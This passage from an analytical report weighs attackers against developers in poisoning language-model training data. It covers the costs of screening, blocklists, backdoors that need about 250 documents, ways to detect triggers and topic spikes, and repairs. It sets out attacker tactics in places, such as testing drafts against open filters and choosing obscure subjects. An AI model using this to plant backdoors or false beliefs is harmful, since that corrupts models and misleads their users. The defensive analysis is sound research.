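A shared list gives a lot of power to whoever maintains it. Akerlof warned in 1970 that institutions set up to solve the lemons problem could concentrate power, "with ill consequences of their own". If one laboratory wrongly drops the county newspaper, others can still train on it, but if every laboratory uses the same list, a mistake removes the newspaper from all their training data, and its editor may never learn why. A government could also press the list's maintainers to add its critics.

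People already disagree about such lists. In December 2022 the Global Disinformation Index, whose ratings helped advertisers decide which sites to avoid, put the *New York Post* and *Reason* among the ten American news sites at greatest risk of carrying disinformation. Both publish plenty of accurate reporting, which a developer would lose by dropping them entirely.

Maintainers can reduce this danger by listing what a site does instead of judging whether it is truthful. The label "automatically republishes RT" is easier to prove than "unreliable", and easier for the site's owner to challenge. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) proposes a similar approach for science, with evidence attached to particular claims and versions of a paper so that other researchers can contest it.

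Developers could also drop a site only if it appears on two lists. If each list includes 80% of propaganda sites and 1% of sound ones, and their mistakes are unrelated, 64% of propaganda sites and 0.01% of sound ones would appear on both. In practice, maintainers read the same research and copy from one another, so the lists would share more of their mistakes than this.

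## Whether defence can keep pace as prices fall

The last of the six premises is that falling prices will not close the gap between attackers and developers. Attackers use language models to write, and developers use them to screen and verify, so cheaper models save money for both. Which side gains more depends on how fast each price falls and on costs unrelated to models.

### How fast models are getting cheaper

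Estimates of how fast AI prices are falling differ. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) highlights an example from that research. Scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025 and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna in mid-2026. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025.

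Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. The list price per token for a given level of ability fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, and did not fall at all in 2026. Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale, while the other two studies follow the cheapest model that can do a given job. Someone who wants a billion documents written or screened will look for the cheapest model, so the faster estimates are probably the better guide here. Zhu also found no clear fall in the price of a completed task, but those data include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in Roodman's research.

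Model prices have fallen fastest for difficult work. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the price of achieving the highest scores on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year, while the price of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Writing a plausible article is easy, and the cheapest models already do it for 0.13 cents, but checking one takes more skill. Model fees may therefore fall faster for checking than for writing. But a developer who insists on the newest models will see no saving, because the price of running frontier models rose between 3- and 18-fold a year.

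Training corpora have also grown, from about 2 trillion tokens for Llama 2 in 2023 to more than 32 trillion for DeepSeek's V4 models in 2026, or about 2.6-fold a year. If prices fall 5-fold a year, the cost of running a whole corpus through a model of fixed ability roughly halves each year. If prices fall at Zhu's rate, that cost rises by more than half each year.

The amount of machine-written text is also growing. *VEX-Bench* cites an estimate that language models produce about 30 trillion tokens a week, nearly as many as the whole V4 corpus contains. Most of that is presumably private conversation and program code that never reaches the public web. But 24% of Common Crawl pages now contain AI-written or AI-edited text, and that share has been rising by about 8 percentage points a year. At that rate, it would reach half in late 2029.

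The fall in the price of checking is much better documented than any improvement in its accuracy. Progress in accuracy is harder to measure, partly because the tests by Chen and colleagues used models from 2024.

### What falling prices do to the unit ratio

If writing and checking get cheaper at the same rate, the ratio of their unit costs stays the same. At *VEX-Bench*'s average prices, a check costs 17.86 cents and an article costs 1.45 cents, a ratio of 12 that would not change if both prices fell tenfold.

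The costs of producing and screening out false text will probably fall at different rates, because 11.46 of the 17.86 cents pays for web searches. The table shows how the ratio changes if model fees fall tenfold a year.

| Search fees | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall tenfold a year | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Halve every year | 12 | 44 | 202 |
| Stay the same | 12 | 83 | 795 |

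The ratio in the last row makes the developers' position look worse than it is. The price of a check falls in that row, from 17.9 to 11.5 cents. The ratio rises because the cost of writing drops almost to zero, which saves the attacker less than 1.5 cents an article. The saving hardly matters for comments, because each one that reaches the corpus costs about $1.27, and writing accounts for less than 3 cents of that.

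Search fees set a minimum cost for verification, however cheap the AI agent becomes. For the 3.15 billion web pages in Olmo 3's training text, searches alone would cost $361 million, about 131 times as much as training the model. If search fees fell along with model fees, it would take about two years at Roodman's rate, just over three years at a 5-fold annual fall, and more than ten years at Zhu's rate before verifying every page cost no more than training Olmo 3 did.

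Human review has a higher minimum cost. The Japanese annotators' work cost $7.50 per claim, and wages are not falling. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues expect a similar bottleneck in network security, where AI may find many more problems than there is capacity to act on. A developer could soon have cheap software that flags ten million doubtful pages but too few people to settle the disputed ones.

Screening gains the most from falling prices because it needs neither searches nor people. If judging a page takes as much work as answering one GPQA question, having a model of o3's ability judge all of Olmo 3's web pages would have cost about $945 million in January 2025 and about $1.3 million in mid-2026, which is less than half the cost of training Olmo 3. Such a model would recognise a lot of false chemistry, but it would still lack facts such as how much lead is in one town's water.

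### The case for the attacker

Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, argue that filtering training data only makes attackers send more of it. If a filter removes a share p of the planted documents, an attacker who needs n of them in the corpus submits

n/(1 − p)

A backdoor takes about 250 poisoned documents. If a filter removes 90% of them, an attacker needs 2,500, and if it removes 99%, the attacker needs 25,000. Writing 25,000 articles costs about $360 at *VEX-Bench*'s average price. Xu and colleagues conclude that neither 2,500 nor 25,000 documents is a barrier at the scale of the web. None of the defence papers they surveyed reports how much a filter costs an attacker relative to the attacker's budget. They want such papers to report this figure, which is close to what the exchange ratio measures.

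An attacker doesn't need to know how strong the filter is, because they can send far more documents than necessary without weakening the backdoor. When Xu and colleagues planted a backdoor in a small model, it worked 60% to 79% of the time with 50 documents and every time with 250. Adding more, up to 5,000, made little difference.

Ordinary quality filters may remove far less than 90% of poisoned text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested text from Poison Fountain, through which opponents of AI offer websites deliberately corrupted text to feed to crawlers. A widely used quality classifier rated 42.6% of it good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of ordinary English pages from a raw crawl. An attacker facing only that classifier would need to send 2.3 times as many documents as with no filter. The paper also compared three published sets of poisoned data with their clean versions and found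 that survival rates differed by at most 6.4 percentage points.

The next table applies the formula to a backdoor and to a false belief. For the belief, it uses the upper end of the range that Slocum and colleagues found. It assumes that the attacker posts comments and spends $1.27 to get each one past the ordinary filters before it reaches the extra filter.

| Extra filter removes | Documents for a backdoor | Cost | Documents for a belief | Cost |
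|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 250 | $320 | 10,000 | $12,700 |
| 90% | 2,500 | $3,200 | 100,000 | $127,000 |
| 99% | 25,000 | $32,000 | 1 million | $1.27 million |
| 99.99% | 2.5 million | $3.2 million | 100 million | $127 million |

### Testing the attacker's premises

Another document costs almost nothing to write but more to place. Only about 4% of posted comments survive the ordinary filters, so the 25,000 documents in the third row require some 630,000 comments. The 2.5 million in the last row require 63 million, nearly one for every page with comments in Common Crawl's October archive. The belief in the last row would need billions, far more than there are pages to put them on. A filter that only forces the attacker to post more comments can therefore still stop the attack if it raises the number enough.

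AI agents may make placing false text cheaper by filling in forms and running accounts. But they can do little about the price of SIM cards for phone verification, and websites can make posting harder. Graf and colleagues found that WordPress, a popular program for building websites, runs 85% of the pages with comments. All three of their automated methods could post on test copies of WordPress with anonymous comments switched on. If WordPress changed its default settings to require an account or limit how fast a visitor can post, it could raise the attacker's costs on most of the pages with comments at once.

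Articles on an attacker's own website cost much less to place, but one blocklist entry can remove them all.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their formula assumes an approximately independent filter, meaning that catching one document does not make the others easier to catch. This assumption is the weakest part of their argument. If an attacker sends 2,500 documents to get 250 past a filter that catches 90%, the other 2,250 end up among the rejects, all containing the same trigger phrase. A developer who notices the phrase can find the 250 that got through with a simple text search. Using several triggers would not help the attacker, because each would probably need about 250 surviving documents of its own.

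A campaign to plant a belief leaves a different pattern, a jump in the number of pages on one subject. If 50 pages discussed the town's water last year and 2,050 discuss it this year, software that sorts pages by subject can detect the jump without judging any claim. Real news causes jumps too, as it did in Flint, so a jump is a reason to verify the story, not to delete it. One careful check could then be enough to decide whether to keep the 2,000 added pages.

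Such patterns are hard to find in practice. Filters reject most of the web for ordinary reasons, so the 2,250 documents would be among billions of other rejected documents. A trigger made of common words would not stand out, and 250 documents spread over a year might not either.

Adding more poison does not always make an attack easier to detect. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for multimodal training data, such as images with captions, that estimates how much poison is present. When one kind of attack made up 20% of the data, the filter removed all of it and hardly anything else, cutting the attack's success rate from 99.2% to 4%. When another kind made up 10% of the data, the filter caught all of it, but at 20% it caught only 3.4% of the poison and the attack still worked 90% of the time. Both proportions are far higher than anyone could reach on the web, so the results do not show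 which outcome is more likely there.

The attacker can also benefit when documents don't pass or fail a filter independently. If one version of an article gets past, similar versions probably will too. Someone who publishes on their own site can test drafts against open filters first and may then need hardly more than 250 documents. This did not work for Graf and colleagues' comments, because the score depended mostly on the surrounding page.

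A developer who knows the subject of an attack can remove nearly all of the planted documents. The list of technical terms in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the biology papers it was meant to remove. That filter alone would force an attacker to send 50 times as much text to get the same amount through. If the developer knows the trigger phrase, dropping every page that contains it removes all the planted documents, however many the attacker sends. This also removes any sound pages that contain the phrase, but there will be few if the phrase is unusual.

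The remaining premise is that an attack needs a fixed number of documents regardless of the size of the corpus, and the evidence for it comes from backdoors. Nobody has shown that it holds for beliefs, where the planted text has to compete with true text. If planting a belief requires a certain share of the text on its subject, the attacker's costs rise as people publish more true pages about it, so growing corpora help the defender.

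Xu and colleagues are right that a filter's removal rate does not by itself measure safety. Their argument applies best to a developer who judges each document separately and throws away the rejects without looking for patterns, which is roughly how ordinary quality filters work.

### The defender's advantages

The developer's main advantage is that one round of screening can cover many attacks. In the invented example, a round cost 27 times as much as a single attack but about a quarter as much as 100 attacks together. Cheaper models may attract more attackers, which would raise the attackers' combined spending but not the cost of screening.

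Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, gives a condition for this advantage in a mathematical model of cybersecurity. An attacker can choose among many fronts, while the defender must divide a limited capacity to process warning signs among them all. The number of fronts stops mattering if everything learned on one helps equally on all the others, but if nothing learned carries over, a defender with enough fronts does little better than one with no defence.

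Sharing even a small part of what each front detects greatly reduces the advantage an attacker gains by spreading out. In Bono's formula, spreading over 1,000 fronts initially gives the attacker a 1,000-fold advantage over attacking a single front if the defender shares nothing. If each front benefits from a tenth of what the others detect, the advantage falls to about 10-fold.

For training data, the fronts are websites, languages and subjects. The Pravda network satisfies Bono's condition fairly well, because its sites copy the same sources and share technical features, so exposing a few helps to find the rest. But if two unrelated people plant stories about lead in one town and arsenic in another, finding one story may not help to find the other. In Bono's model, an attacker also gains more from learning to evade a detection tool when the defender relies on it more.

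The developer's second advantage is that it filters a text after the attacker has published it. The attacker cannot revise a copy that a crawler has already archived, and the developer may screen that copy with filters that did not exist when it was archived. After two years, the same screening budget buys about 169 times as much work from a model of given ability if prices fall at Roodman's rate, 25 times as much if they fall 5-fold a year, and 2.8 times as much if they fall at Zhu's rate.

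Developers have less time to screen new text. When a developer collects pages that repeat a new false story, most of them may be only a few weeks old. The developer could hold back pages from unfamiliar sites for a year, as Carlini and colleagues suggest holding back Wikipedia's snapshots for a day. The training data would then include less about recent events, but a chatbot can look those up.

Developers can also screen old corpora again. When VIGINUM exposed the first Pravda sites, anyone who had already collected their pages could delete them before training the next model. Journalists' corrections also accumulate, so a news story that was impossible to check in the week it appeared may be easy to check a year later. This does not help with false pages on subjects that no reporter investigates.

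Some false text will get through, but the developer has further chances to weaken its effect. In Graf and colleagues' experiment, comments written as ordinary prose, without labels such as "Q:" and "A:", shifted the largest model's preference by 18 percentage points, and post-training removed the whole shift. The labelled versions kept an effect of 2 or 3 points after post-training, but a filter can easily recognise the most obvious labels. An attacker may therefore have to choose between text that is hard to filter and text whose effect survives post-training, although the evidence for this is weak because it comes from only five small models.

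### Finding and repairing the damage

All of these advantages are weaker if the developer does not know what to look for, because it has to defend every subject and an attacker picks only one. Asking a finished model a million questions about local water supplies would cost $400 at 0.04 cents a question, but it would be hard to get a million correct answers to compare with the model's.

Testing for a backdoor is harder still, because the model behaves normally until somebody uses the trigger. Xu and colleagues had a fully backdoored model produce 100,000 pieces of text from random beginnings, then searched them for fragments of the text it had learned to produce after the trigger, and found none. This is the cheapest kind of test, and more sophisticated tests of a model's internal workings might do better.

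A developer that discovers an attack can retrain from a copy of the model saved before the first planted document. But if an attacker's 250 documents are spread evenly through the corpus, the first one appears on average when training is only 0.4% complete. For Olmo 3 32B, returning to that point would save about $11,000 of the $2.75 million training cost. If all the planted text was in a batch that the model reached 90% of the way through training, repeating the rest would cost about $275,000. Keeping a record of when each source enters training is therefore a cheap precaution.

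The other option is further training on clean text. Xu and colleagues tried 17 versions of this on a model with 7 billion parameters. The mildest version that removed the backdoor also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by 5.4 percentage points. A model that had never had a backdoor lost 5.7 points from the same treatment, so the treatment caused the drop.

This makes the treatment a poor precaution, because applying it to every model would damage the sound ones too. A large laboratory with better data could probably do less damage, and the researchers do not present their settings as suitable for real use. Souly and colleagues found that repair is much easier when the developer knows what the attacker planted.

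Xu and colleagues found a cheaper repair, but it requires a saved copy of the model from immediately before the poisoning. Moving the poisoned model's weights 5% of the way back towards that copy cut the backdoor's success rate from 98% to 10% without harming the model's general knowledge. There is usually no such copy in pretraining on web text, because planted and sound documents arrive together.

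### When each side gains

Falling prices favour the developer if the cost of screening a token falls faster than training corpora grow. Corpora have recently grown about 2.6-fold a year. The estimates by Roodman and by Gundlach and colleagues of how fast that cost is falling easily meet this condition, but Zhu's does not. The condition matters most for claims that a model can judge from what it already knows. A developer also has to pay for the screening, and each developer has a reason to leave it to others.

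Adding more documents makes an attack easier to detect when they share a feature that software can find across the web, such as a trigger phrase, a group of sites or a sudden interest in one town. Each extra document then raises the risk that the developer will find the shared feature and remove them all. This helps developers against large propaganda networks and against anyone who tries to beat a filter by sending a hundred times as many documents.

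The attacker gains when a few hundred documents are enough and leave no visible pattern, or when checking the claim requires a search, a phone call or a visit. Cheaper models do little to lower the cost of those checks. A fall in the price of placing text would help the attacker much more. At half a cent a comment, overcoming even the 99% filter in the table would cost only $3,200.

Raising the price of an attack will drive away attackers who want a profit, but governments may continue. In Bono's model, attackers who value the target enough respond to better shared detection by switching to simpler, less powerful attacks. An attacker targeting training data could, for example, give up a network of 150 sites and instead plant a few hundred pages on a subject hardly anyone writes about.
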